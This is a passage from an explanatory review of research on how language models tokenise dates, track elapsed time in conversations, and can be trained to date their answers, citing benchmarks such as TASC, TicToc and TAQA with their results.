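F = 0.10 × (1 if a part is split) + 0.10 × (1 if a separator is lost) + 0.05 × (number of extra tokens) + 0.30 × θ

Here θ measures how much the tokens differ from those of the clean split, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. Llama 3, for example, splits 10271606 (27 October 1606) into 102, 716 and 06, while a clean split is 10, 27 and 1606. Llama 3 produces no extra tokens and there is no separator to lose, but it breaks up the month, day and year and none of its tokens match, so F = 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40.

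Bhatia and colleagues then tested ten models with questions about dates in various formats. In one task, the models had to decide whether two differently written dates were the same. In another, they had to calculate dates, such as the date 10,000 days before 5/4/2025. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Same date or not | Date arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 97.2% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.7% | 56.7% |
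| Qwen 2.5 14B | 94.6% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.2% | 34.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 89.0% | 31.3% |

All the models could usually recognise the same date in two formats, though a yes-or-no question is easier to get right by luck. They found arithmetic much harder. OLMo 2 7B did better at arithmetic than Qwen 2.5 14B, which has twice as many weights, and its tokenizer splits dates far less (an average F of 0.15, against 0.55). This fits the idea that splitting dates hurts performance, but the two models differ in many other ways.

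Across six models and four historical periods, accuracy on dates fell as F rose, with a correlation of −0.61. GPT-4o mini scored 70.5% on dates from 2010 to 2025, 61.7% on dates before 2000, and 58.2% on dates after 2025. Across date formats, the correlation was −0.42. GPT-4o mini scored 71.2% on dates with slashes, such as 14/03/2025, and 61.2% on the same kind of date without slashes.

These correlations don't prove that the tokens cause the errors. Dates in 1606 or 2121 are also rarer in training text than dates in 2015, and models do worse on rare material of any kind. Dates with slashes are more common and easier to read than dates without them, even though they break into more tokens, so the number of tokens can't be the whole problem. A direct test would be to train two models that are identical except that one always keeps the year, month and day in separate tokens.

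Bhatia and colleagues also looked for the layer at which a model's internal state first shows reliably whether two dates are the same. For dates before 2010, this happened halfway through the smallest Qwen model but only 14% of the way through one with seven billion weights. They conclude that larger models reassemble split dates sooner. The pattern was less clear for dates from 2010 to 2025, where the three larger models all needed between 57% and 61% of their layers and the smallest never reached that point.

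The open models in this study had at most 14 billion weights, so its scores are not a good measure of what the leading models of late 2026 can do. A model that can run code can also avoid the problem by using a standard date library, which subtracts 10,000 days without error.

The question about 5/4/2025 would still have two correct answers. An American reads the date as 4 May, which gives 17 December 1997, and a British reader reads it as 5 April, which gives 18 November 1997. Before it runs any code, the model has to work out which date the user meant and whether the day of service counts.

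## Knowing the date and acting on it

Suppose a user tells an assistant on 1 March that she has a medical check-up on 6 May that requires fasting. On 5 June she returns to the same conversation and asks how to plan her evening. To answer sensibly, the assistant has to find out the current date, work out that the check-up was due a month ago, and leave the fasting instructions out of its reply. A model can get the date right and recognise that the check-up date has passed, but still tell her to fast.

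Gemini 2.5 made a similar mistake in the document review described earlier. Recent experiments that test each ability separately show that most current models can get the date and do the arithmetic, but often don't change their answer accordingly.

### An appointment that has passed

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, tested the check-up case and others like it. They call the situation session rekindling: a user resumes an old conversation after a long silence, and nothing in the record has changed except the date. For a booking m with the date d(m), and a present date t, they define the state that the reply should assume:

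- upcoming, if t < d(m)
- passed-unresolved, if t > d(m)

In June, the appointment is "unresolved" because the record doesn't show whether the user attended, missed or moved it, so a good reply neither prepares her for the check-up nor assumes that she went. If she asks for advice as of another date, t is that date. The required state affects only questions about what to do. If she asks which day she booked, the answer is always 6 May.

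The researchers wrote conversations in Chinese about 14 kinds of event, including visa interviews, thesis defences and kindergarten admissions, and added five more kinds for two of the conditions. In each conversation, the model sees the booking, some preparation notes, an unrelated invitation and the user's earlier plan to rest tonight and try again tomorrow, and the user asks how to plan tonight. A simulated clock sets the date of this question to 15 days or one day before the event, or 30 or 120 days after it. The model learns the date in one of five ways.

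| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Natural | No date, but a clock tool it can call |
| Delivered | The current date and time in the user's message |
| Forced | The result of a clock call, inserted before it replies |
| Relation | A note giving the current date, the event date and whether the event date has passed |
| User-reference | An instruction to answer as of a named date |

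The note in the Relation condition contains a date relation, an explicit statement of whether a date lies before or after the present.

Su and colleagues collected 940 replies from five models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B, hy3 and qwen3-vl-plus. All except qwen3-vl-plus show the reasoning they write before they answer. These four called the clock tool in 157 of 168 replies (93.5%) when nobody had given them the date, and in only 30 of 168 (17.9%) when the user's message contained it. In a separate test of date arithmetic with the dates written out, each of the four answered at least 69 of 70 questions correctly.

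They were much worse at using the result. The researchers compared 40 pairs of replies to the same conversation, one from the day before the event and one from 30 days after it, and the model had called the clock in every case. All 40 replies from the day before correctly treated the event as upcoming, but 17 of the 40 replies from 30 days after it still treated it as upcoming.

The models' reasoning shows that they had usually noticed the date. Across the Natural, Delivered and Forced conditions, the researchers examined 346 replies from after the event in which a model with visible reasoning had the current date. In 342 of these, the reasoning stated that the event date had passed, but 116 of them still advised the user to prepare. The other four gave the same outdated advice without stating this in their reasoning. Failing to notice the date can therefore explain at most four of the 120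 errors.

In the check-up conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote in its reasoning that 6 May was a month ago, but its reply still advised the user to write down the appointment time, check her name and the clinic's location, go to bed early and try again tomorrow. Given the same conversation and clock reading, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped the check-up and replied with a question about which coming event she wanted to plan for.

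### Telling the model that the date has passed

The table shows how many replies from after the event still treated it as upcoming.

| Model | Natural | Delivered | Forced | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 of 21 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
| hy3 | 5 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 27 of 38 | 0 of 37 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22 of 26 | 17 of 27 | 21 of 38 | 0 of 38 |
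| qwen3-vl-plus | 25 of 26 | 2 of 28 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 |

The models failed for different reasons. qwen3-vl-plus never called the clock after the event date, and almost all its errors disappeared once it had the date. DeepSeek-V4-Flash nearly always called the clock itself, so inserting a clock result reduced its errors only from 21 to 19 out of 25 in matched conversations. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made no errors in any condition, so not all language models have this problem.

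Across all five models, putting the date in the user's message reduced errors from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs. Inserting a clock result reduced them from 73 to 32 in 124 pairs, and stating the date relation reduced them from 73 to zero in 123 pairs.

In 342 of 346 cases, the models had already written that the event had passed, which suggests that working this out was not the main difficulty, although Su and colleagues conclude that it was. The User-reference condition also removed the errors without stating whether the event came before or after the date. When the user asked for advice as of a date 30 days after the event, none of 69 replies treated the event as upcoming. When the date was 15 days before the event, all 70 replies correctly treated it as upcoming. The models could evidently compare the dates and act on the result when the request made the date part of the task. The note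 about the date relation probably helped mainly by drawing attention to the date rather than by supplying a missing calculation.

The note may also lead a model to assume that the user attended the event. In the Relation condition, 102 of 189 replies (54%) contained words associated with completing the event, although nothing in the record showed that the user had attended. The share of replies that assumed attendance is probably lower, because the word search also counted hedged phrases such as "if you have finished the check-up". Wrongly assuming attendance could matter to someone who missed a visa interview and needs to rebook. Adding that the outcome is unknown might improve the note, but Su and colleagues did not test this.

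The models did not make fewer errors after a longer silence. In the Natural condition, errors barely changed, from 34 of 55 after 30 days to 35 of 55 after 120 days. In the Forced condition, they rose from 18 to 30 out of 93. The greater age of the booking apparently didn't help the models avoid the error, though a person would find it stranger to prepare for an appointment from four months ago than for one from last month.

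### Water before sedation

The question about the evening is open-ended, so a model has some reason to look through the user's plans. People often ask much narrower questions. *Before You Continue* (2026) introduces TASC (Temporal Action Safety in Conversation), a benchmark that tests whether models detect when a narrow request would break an earlier rule about timing.

In one example, a user is due to have a tooth extracted under sedation at 11:30. The assistant has explained that she can drink clear fluids only until two hours before arrival. At 10:05 she asks whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips.

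1. Two hours before an 11:30 arrival is 9:30, so that is the cutoff.
2. She is asking at 10:05, 35 minutes after the cutoff.
3. Both ways of drinking the water would break the rule, so the reply should tell her not to drink it. If she has already started, she should tell the clinic.

Kimi K3 recommended steady sips. That would have been reasonable at 9:10, when she could still drink. The question would be worded the same at both times, so a model that considers only the wording will give the same advice.

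TASC's main set has 3,418 inputs built from 128 templates, covering activities such as taking medicine, storing food, applying sealant and returning a rental car. Some rules set a minimum wait and others a deadline. A few set a window, such as taking a blood sample between 110 and 130 minutes after an earlier event. Each input takes one of three forms:

- a direct question about how much time has passed or remains
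- an ordinary request that doesn't mention the rule
- the same ordinary request, with the current time and elapsed time added to the system prompt

Many of the ordinary requests are harmless, so the benchmark also measures false alarms. A reply counts as catching a violation only if it identifies the timing conflict and changes its advice. The table shows eight of the 13 models.

| Model | Elapsed time correct | Violations caught | False alarms |
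|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.7% | 84.9% | 7.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 47.8% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 47.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 36.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.1% | 30.2% | 2.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 99.6% | 27.8% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.1% | 8.2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average of all 13 | 92.4% | 30.5% | 2.0% |

Claude Opus 5 caught far more violations than any other model, but it also raised the most false alarms. A standard way to separate accuracy from a general readiness to warn is

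d′ = z(share of violations caught) − z(share of false alarms)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. This gives about 2.5 for Opus 5 and 2.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Opus 5 still comes out ahead, but by less than the 38-point difference in violations caught suggests. Part of its lead comes from warning more readily. That may be a good trade when the alternative is drinking before sedation, though less so when the risk is over-steeped coffee.

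When a conversation contained no information about the time and the request might break a rule, the correct reply was to ask how long it had been. Models did this in only 3.7% of cases. Opus 5 again did best, at 16.7%.

### Where the violations get lost

The direct questions and the ordinary requests in the main set mostly come from different scenarios, so the gap between 92.4% and 30.5% could partly reflect differences in difficulty between those scenarios. To control for this, the researchers wrote 33 more scenarios and gave every model all three forms of each, which produced 428 complete model-scenario pairs.

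| Result | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Caught the violation in the ordinary request | 142 |
| Missed it, and got the elapsed time wrong when asked | 60 |
| Missed it, got the elapsed time right, and caught it once the system prompt stated the time | 119 |
| Missed it, got the elapsed time right, and still missed it once the system prompt stated the time | 107 |

Poor arithmetic could explain at most 60 of the 286 misses, or 21%. In the other 226, the model could calculate the elapsed time but didn't use it. Stating the time in the system prompt fixed about half of these.

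Over the 33 scenarios, stating the time raised the share of violations caught from 33.2% to 62.6%. In the main set, the share rose less, from 33.6% to 41.6% on 250 matched inputs. False alarms hardly changed (2.0% and 2.2%), so most of the extra warnings were warranted.

This effect is weaker than that of the note in Su and colleagues' study, which removed every error. The difference most likely arises because the note gave the model the conclusion it needed, that the appointment date had passed. TASC's added line gives the elapsed time but not the rule, so the model still has to recall the two-hour limit, compare it with the elapsed time and infer that the water matters. A fairer comparison would add a line to TASC saying that the cutoff for fluids passed 35 minutes ago.

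The form in which models receive the time also affects how many violations they catch. In 178 matched pairs, models caught 36.1% of violations when every message had a timestamp, and 18.6% when the conversation gave the time of the earlier event and the system prompt gave the current time. Both versions contain enough information to calculate the elapsed time. Models did almost as well when the user's message implied how much time had passed, for example by mentioning a night's sleep, as when they had a timestamp (41.4% against 46.9%), though that comparison has only 39 pairs.

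Models did worse when they had to infer more from the request. They caught 44.0% of violations when the user was taking the action at that moment, but 28.2% when the user reported having just done it. In a small set of templates, adding eight exchanges of small talk between the rule and the request reduced the share of violations caught from 19.2% to 12.9%. Models did only modestly better when the stakes were higher, catching 35.5% of violations involving medication, medical procedures and emergencies, compared with 21.9% of those with harmless results.

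### Deciding whether to check again

An earlier tool result can also go out of date. An assistant that looked up a share price three hours ago should look it up again before answering a question about it, but it can reuse a result that doesn't change, such as the radius of the Earth.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built a dataset called TicToc to test whether assistants call a tool or answer directly when they should. It has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, each with three delays before the last question. For fast-changing information such as share prices, the delays average three seconds, three minutes and three hours. For slow-changing information such as baggage rules, they average three minutes, three days and three months. At least five people judged what the assistant should do in each case, and the researchers kept the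 3,016 cases with clear agreement.

They scored 18 models by how often they made the same choice as the human judges:

score = ½ × (share of "call" cases where the model called + share of "answer" cases where it answered)

A model that always calls a tool gets all of the first group right and none of the second, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing. No model scored much above 55% without timestamps, or above 65% with a timestamp on every message. Writing out the elapsed time, as in "2 minutes passed", added at most about four points. This fits TASC's finding that arithmetic is only a small part of the problem.

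With timestamps, most models called tools more often in both groups, including cases where people thought it unnecessary. They also called tools more often in conversations with more turns, even when the delays were similar. The models may have used the length of a conversation as a rough sign that information was old. Length is a poor guide to age because a user can exchange 20 messages in ten minutes or send two messages a month apart.

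The comparison with people is not quite even because the human judges saw all three delays for a conversation side by side, which made it obvious that the delay mattered, while a model saw one at a time. The researchers also discarded surveys in which a judge repeatedly preferred tool use after a short delay but not after a longer one. People who saw only one delay might have agreed less with the final labels.

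Cheng and colleagues tried three ways to improve the models' choices, and training worked much better than the other two. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules helped o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models from 2025, but did little for most others.

They used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model two possible responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Clear cases counted for more than doubtful ones. If S is the judges' average rating, from 0 for a direct answer to 3 for a tool call, the required gap between the two responses grew with

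margin = |S − 1.5|

The researchers trained five open models with up to eight billion weights on 50 scenarios and tested them on the other 26. All five improved greatly, so they had learned more than the right choices for particular scenarios. However, the test covers only whether the models decide to call a tool, not whether they would use the new result properly. *TIME* (2026) instead trains on timestamped conversations and empty messages that represent the passing of time.

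### Whether a model can sense the delay

A language model does no computation between messages, so it cannot remember a month-long gap in a conversation the way a person can. It might still estimate some durations from the amount of text, because longer text usually takes longer to produce.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, call this the Token-Time Hypothesis and write it as

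elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token

A model generates tokens at a fairly constant rate, but the time per token in a user's messages varies widely, because someone can paste a thousand words in a second or write three words after a month away. Even if the hypothesis is correct, a model can't use it to work out how long the woman with the check-up was away.

The researchers showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot replies and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. With no other information, the models chose the longer text 67% to 92% of the time. The researchers then added token counts and timestamps that made the longer reply appear faster. Qwen 2.5 7B followed the timestamps 13% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 40%, and QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before answering, 99%. The other models often relied on length even when they had better evidence, much as TicToc's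 models seem to have done.

In a second experiment, users said they were in a hurry. Most models gave shorter answers, and their accuracy stayed about the same or rose. Wang and colleagues think this may show awareness of time, but they acknowledge that a request for a "quick" answer may produce a "brief" one simply because the two words are close in meaning. In a third experiment, models had to reach a bomb on a grid before it exploded, and every token of reasoning used up time. Some wrote less as the deadline approached, but the game displayed the remaining seconds at each step, so they didn't need to sense time passing.

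Other tests give little reason to think that models can track real time unaided. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), models' estimates of how long they would take on multi-step tasks were five to ten times too long. Estimates made after the tasks were even less accurate. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) gave negotiating models four to six minutes to reach a deal. They did better when each turn included the seconds left, which would have made little difference if they could track time themselves.

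### Why the answer stays the same

A model can give an outdated answer because it doesn't consider how much time has passed, or because it does but fails to update its answer. In Cheng and colleagues' study, fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts from six Qwen3 models contained a timestamp, so the elapsed time rarely entered the reasoning. In Su and colleagues' study, the model's reasoning nearly always included the elapsed time, but the model still gave the old advice. A reminder to check the time might help with the first failure, but it can't do much about the second.

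One explanation for both is that the model focuses on the user's latest request and neglects everything else. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with situations such as a user putting a cello in a taxi's boot and later saying that they have arrived. A helpful assistant would remind them about the cello. When asked directly, GPT-4o recalled at least 98% of such details in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. But it gave the reminder unprompted in over 90% of cases in the shortest conversations and under 40% in the longest.

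The crowding effect appeared when the user made another request in the same message. With the extra request, GPT-4.1's score on time-dependent reminders fell from 58.7% to 35.0%. When the user had explicitly asked for a warning earlier, its score fell from 81.1% to 51.0%. In the sedation example, the question about gulps or sips is the distracting request, and the user has never asked the assistant to keep track of the time.

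A question can also carry an outdated assumption. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests cases in which a user's later statement makes an earlier one out of date, such as mentioning a broken leg after talking about cycling to work. In the simpler cases, where both statements concern the same thing, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the outdated facts when asked about them, but corrected the assumption only 30% of the time when a question took the old fact for granted. Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76% but used the new information in only 39% of ordinary requests. The gap can appear even when no date has passed, so it is probably a general weakness in applying old context to new requests, and problems with time are one case of it.

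Su and colleagues offer three more specific explanations. The model may read "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes as referring to the new evening. It may reuse the old checklist because that is the nearest concrete plan it can offer. Or it may call the clock out of habit and ignore the result. The third explanation fits poorly, because the models used the clock reading in their reasoning. The first is plausible, since some replies copied the plan to rest tonight and try again tomorrow almost word for word. If it is correct, the experiment encouraged the error by including that plan in the notes. Running the same conversations without the plan would show how much it contributed.

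Making models warn more often would not solve the problem by itself. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort gave 98% of the necessary reminders, but when the user had already dealt with the problem or the action had become harmless, it stayed silent only 44% of the time. TASC's false-alarm rates are much lower, perhaps because none of its harmless requests involve a problem the user has already solved.

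### How far the results apply

All these conversations are artificial, and TASC generated 18,373 inputs and kept those that best distinguished between models and between forms of the question. The 30.5% is therefore not an estimate of how often assistants catch such problems in daily life. The 33 extra scenarios did not go through this selection and show the same gap, so the gap is more convincing than the exact percentage.

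Language models also did most of the grading. In Su and colleagues' study, two automated judges agreed on whether the reply still treated the event as upcoming in 366 of 379 cases, but both could have made the same mistake. In TASC, one human annotator checked the recorded labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the annotator's agreement with those labels was 0.53 for a sample of the main set and 0.71 for the extra scenarios. Agreement was lowest for harmless requests, where the annotator saw some false alarms that the automated grading had missed, so the actual false-alarm rates may be higher than the table shows.

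Claude Opus 5 was one of the models tested, and it also settled disagreements between TASC's judges. This can't explain why it scored highest, because the main set contains only 233 corrected labels. Even if all of them had turned misses by Opus 5 into catches, it would still have had the highest score without them.

Replies to the same case also vary. When Su and colleagues repeated 48 of their cases, the judgement of whether the reply treated the event as upcoming changed at least once in 13 of them. Differences of one or two replies between models therefore mean little, but this variation is far too small to explain the difference between 21 of 25 and 0 of 21.

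The tests make the task easier than it usually is in practice, because they give each message a time. As far as TASC's researchers know, widely used chat products don't do this, and at most put the current date or time in the system prompt. A model that knows only that it is now 10:05 can work out that the cutoff for fluids has passed, because the appointment has a fixed time. But if a user says in one message that they "just now" took a tablet and asks about another in the next, the model can't tell whether ten minutes or ten hours have passed, so it has to ask, which the models rarely did.

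Developers could fix part of this without waiting for better models. Software can record when each message arrives and compare stored dates with the current date, as calendar apps already do. It could then label an old booking "date passed, outcome unknown" before the model reads it. Chao and colleagues tested a related memory system that marks old entries as outdated when the user provides new information. With GPT-4o mini, it raised the overall score on their benchmark from 8.7% to 68.0%. For appointments, the software would also have to update the labels when a date passes, even if the user says nothing new.

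Labels work best for facts with a clear date, such as appointments and public deadlines. A rule in the middle of a conversation, such as the two-hour limit on fluids, is harder to label because the software first has to recognise it as a rule and work out when it starts to apply. The model still has to connect the time with the request for rules like this.

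## Training models to date their own answers

A label such as "date passed, outcome unknown" helps only if the model acts on it. Developers can train models to do this, and researchers have published methods that teach parts of the skill: linking a fact to its year, preferring newer facts to older ones, saying how old an answer is, and noticing that time has passed. A model can learn one of these without the others.

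### Putting a year on the training text

Most text loses its date before a language model learns from it. The model may see one sentence that calls David Cameron the British prime minister and another that names Theresa May, with nothing to show that the first is from 2011 and the second from 2017. It may then settle on whichever name is more common. A simple remedy is to write the year in front of the text, which Dhingra, Cole and colleagues tested in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2022). They trained T5, an older model with about 740 million weights, in four steps:

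1. Take a sentence from a dated news article.
2. Hide a name or a date in it.
3. Put the article's year in front, as in "year: 2014".
4. Train the model to restore the hidden words.

Training a model to fill in hidden words ordinarily teaches it P(hidden words | sentence). Adding a year prefix to the sentence teaches it P(hidden words | sentence, year) instead, so a user can ask for the 2012 answer by writing "year: 2012" before the question.

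The news articles dated from 2010 to 2018. For comparison, the researchers trained one model on the same articles without the years, and nine others on one year of articles each. The table gives F1 scores on TempLAMA, their set of questions about facts that change. None of the models had trained on articles from 2019 or 2020, so for those years the researchers used the 2018 model to represent the set of nine.

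| Training | Questions about 2010–2018 | Questions about 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No years | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| One model per year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year in front of each sentence | 29.6 | 22.2 |

When asked who led the British government in 2011, the model trained without year prefixes answered Theresa May, while the one trained with them answered David Cameron. But the average gain was small and depended on model size. The smallest T5 gained nothing, while one with 11 billion weights gained about two points over the whole period. The dates were also approximate, because a news article from 2018 may describe a 2012 event, and the prefix then attaches the wrong year to it.

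No model predicted the facts that changed after 2018. The prefix helped on the later questions because the model carried unchanged facts forward more reliably. It also made the model less sure of facts that were likely to change. Dhingra and colleagues wrote 86 sentences about future years, such as "In 2022, the NBA All-Star Game will be in ...", and measured how widely the model spread its probability over a fixed list of cities or countries:

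entropy = −Σ p × log p

The entropy is 0 if one city gets all the probability and about 1.4 if four cities share it equally. For things that move often, such as the All-Star Game, the entropy rose as the year in the prefix got later. For landmarks and other things that rarely or never move, it stayed nearly flat until 2022 and then also began to rise. It should have stayed flat for landmarks. The model had learned a rough version of the survival function, though 86 handwritten sentences are a small test.

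Including the years also reduced the training needed to update the model. To add the news of 2019, the researchers trained it on an equal mix of new and old articles. After 10,000 training steps, it did as well as a model retrained from scratch for 300,000. The model without years forgot more of the older facts as it learned the new ones, presumably because nothing in its training text showed that both could be true.

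*TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) later used separate models to reduce leakage, training small models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. When a question carries a date, the system ignores every model whose slice ends after that date and combines the predictions of the rest. This reduced the number of wrong answers from the future by up to 15%. The remaining errors can't come from later training text, but the test is multiple choice, so the system can still pick a future answer by guessing. The method also leaves the system with older knowledge. If the slices start in January 2013, the system can use only text up to the end of 2020 to answer a question about November 2022.

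All these systems need someone to supply the year. A model trained on dated text has learned how to use the label "year: 2027", but not when to assume that year without being told.

### Moving answers towards the cutoff

*Set the Clock* starts with LLaMA 2 after its main training. The model's answers best matched 2019, and Zhao and colleagues wanted to know whether they could get it to use the newer facts it had learned before its 2022 cutoff.

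Researchers built the TAQA dataset from 20,148 questions whose answers changed repeatedly between 2000 and 2023. The answers come from Wikipedia tables with a column of dates, such as lists of champions or office-holders. GPT-4 wrote each question from a table column, and software extracted the answer for each year. The researchers checked 200 questions by hand and found 185 correct. They used 10,148 questions for training and 9,000 for the final test, and no Wikipedia page supplied questions to both.

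They score an answer by its word overlap with the correct one. If the correct answer is "Eintracht Frankfurt" and the model writes "Frankfurt", every word it wrote is right but it found only half of the words, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A second score gives partial credit for outdated answers. For a target year j, it compares the answer with the correct one for every year i and takes the best result after a discount for distance:

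decayed F1 = max over i of [ F1 against year i × 0.8^|i − j| ]

Suppose the target year is 2022 and the question is who the British prime minister is. The answer "Liz Truss" scores 1. "Theresa May" was last correct in 2019, three years before the target, so it scores 0.8³ = 0.51. "David Cameron" was last correct in 2016, so it scores 0.8⁶ = 0.26.

The researchers tried three methods.

- **Prompting with a year.** Each question ends with "As of year 2022, the answer is", and five sample questions with their 2022 answers come first.
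- **Fine-tuning to a target year.** The model trains on questions paired with their 2022 answers. Neither the training examples nor the test questions mention a year.
- **Adaptive fine-tuning.** The model learns to name the year its knowledge comes from before it answers.

The table shows scores from 0 to 100 for the largest LLaMA 2 model, which has 70 billion weights. In the last column, any answer that was correct at some time since 2000 gets full credit.

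| Method | F1 for 2022 | Decayed F1 for 2022 | F1 for any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 34.1 | 55.9 |
| Prompting with 2022 | 27.4 | 40.3 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning to 2022 | 27.9 | 40.7 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 40.0 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning the model to answer as of 2022 raised its score for that year by 62%. Its score when an answer correct for any year was accepted hardly changed, so the model had learned few new facts but had become better at choosing among those it already had. Two further tests support this. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years did not make its answers more recent, and the gain was no larger on test questions that resembled the training questions. Fine-tuning on an older set of ordinary search questions moved its answers towards 2017, probably because people wrote that set's answers around then. A developer who fine-tunes a model on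 old questions and answers may therefore make it more out of date.

Prompting did almost as well as fine-tuning. The five sample questions were enough without the year (27.6, compared with 24.4 for the year alone), so the model could infer the intended year from a few answers that were correct for that year. The advantage of fine-tuning is that users don't have to supply the year or the sample questions.

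Even after fine-tuning, the model's score for answers correct in 2022 was only half its score for answers correct in any year, which means much of what it recalled was still out of date. The easiest year to set the model to was still 2019. Zhao and colleagues think the training text contained too little about the most recent facts.

The method also ties the model's answers to one year permanently. That year depends on the dates in the training examples, as it did in van Adrichem and colleagues' study, where year-shifted fine-tuning changed the year a small model stated. A LLaMA 2 model set to 2022 will still answer for 2022 in December 2026. The method removes the three-year lag between the model's cutoff and its answers, but it does not adjust for time that passes after training.

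### Naming the year an answer comes from

Adaptive fine-tuning comes closest to producing a model that dates its own answers. To prepare a training example, the researchers ask LLaMA 2 for ten answers to a question as of 2022. If at least one closely matches the correct answer for that year, they label the question 2022. If none does, they try 2021, then 2020, and so on. They then train the model to state the labeled year and give the correct answer for that year. For a question labeled 2022, the response begins "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year 2022, the answer is".

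A model trained to date its answers can use older knowledge without presenting it as current. If it has learned a cup winner for 2020 but not for 2022, it can give the 2020 winner along with the year. The adaptive model scored lower than the others on answers correct for 2022, but highest when answers correct for any year were counted. The effect was stronger in the version with 13 billion weights, whose any-year score rose from 45.5 to 50.2.

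However, the scoring removed everything before the words "the answer is:", including the year, so the good results don't show that the dates attached to the answers were right. A 2017 champion labeled "from year 2022" would have received the same score as one labeled "from year 2017". The dates would be easy to check, since TAQA lists the years in which each answer was correct.

### Why unknown facts are bad training examples

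If a model never learned who won a minor football league in 2022, training it to answer with the winner's name can reduce the error only by making it memorise that one answer or by teaching it to name a team confidently when it doesn't know. The second lesson applies to every obscure question that follows. If the model already gives the right name in some of its answers, training can make that name more likely.

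Zhao and colleagues attribute this argument to a 2023 talk by John Schulman, one of ChatGPT's developers. They applied it by sampling ten answers to each training question and keeping the 5,000 questions on which the samples came closest to the truth. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 20.5 for 2022 when trained on these questions, compared with 19.5 when trained on 5,000 random questions and 19.8 when trained on all 10,148.

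The difference is only about a point, and the researchers did not count invented answers, so this is weak evidence about invention. It does show that a developer loses nothing by leaving the unknown facts out. The problem is most serious for recent facts, because a model is least likely to have learned them. Training a model on last month's news to make it current could teach it to make up more recent news.

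### Training a model to notice the time

The next method trains a model to react to dates in a conversation, without changing the facts it has learned. In *TIME* (January 2026), Susmit Das, an independent researcher, trained four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion weights. Qwen3 normally writes either a long passage of reasoning before every answer or none at all. Das wanted it to reason briefly at the point where something in the conversation called for it, such as a user returning after a week.

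In the training conversations, a user's message can carry a time marker with the date and time. A message that contains only a time marker, called a "tick", represents time passing while nobody writes. The model can also put short blocks of reasoning anywhere in its reply. In one sample conversation, a user goes quiet during late-night study and a tick arrives at 8:35 the next morning. The model reasons that the user may have fallen asleep, then wishes them good morning.

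Training had four stages.

| Stage | Training examples | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,188 | Single messages with a time marker and short reasoning |
| 2 | 5,291 | Two-message conversations with gaps and ticks |
| 3 | 5,878 | Longer conversations, some of which need no reasoning |
| 4 | 128 | Handwritten conversations on widely varied subjects |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the examples for the first three stages. The last set is deliberately small, with 128 conversations that range from therapy to anime debates, vary widely in style, and share only the intended way of reasoning. Every training step used all 128, so that a habit found in only a few would have little influence. Models that stopped this stage too early had not learned the behaviour, while those that trained too long began to repeat themselves endlessly or mix reasoning into their answers.

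Das then wrote a test, TIMEBench, with 77 scenarios in seven categories. Each model answered every scenario ten times. GPT-5.2 marked each reply as a pass or a fail, using only the reply and a description of what the reply had to do. The table shows the percentage of replies that passed for the trained models and for the original Qwen3 models in reasoning mode.

| Category | 8B before | 8B after | 32B before | 32B after |
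|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a long gap between messages | 1 | 65 | 4 | 58 |
| Noticing time that runs backwards or jumps a century | 2 | 45 | 4 | 45 |
| Adapting to a deadline | 20 | 80 | 26 | 76 |
| Using the occasion, such as Christmas | 42 | 70 | 44 | 76 |
| Noticing an impossible date, such as 30 February | 18 | 45 | 32 | 53 |
| Working out when things happened | 58 | 50 | 60 | 64 |
| Using time zones | 90 | 65 | 93 | 82 |
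| Average | 33 | 60 | 37 | 65 |

The models improved most at noticing things, but improved little or got worse at calculating or inferring something from the times. All four models got worse at time zones, for example at working out that a traveller whose clock is six hours behind UTC may be changing planes in Chicago. Shorter reasoning may be the cause, since the 32B model averaged 84 tokens of reasoning per reply after training, down from 911.

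Whole replies also shrank from 1,573 tokens to 333, so the trained model takes less compute to run. The share of malformed replies fell from 18% to 4%, but most of the original faults were formatting marks in the reasoning, and Qwen3 with reasoning turned off also had a rate of 4%.

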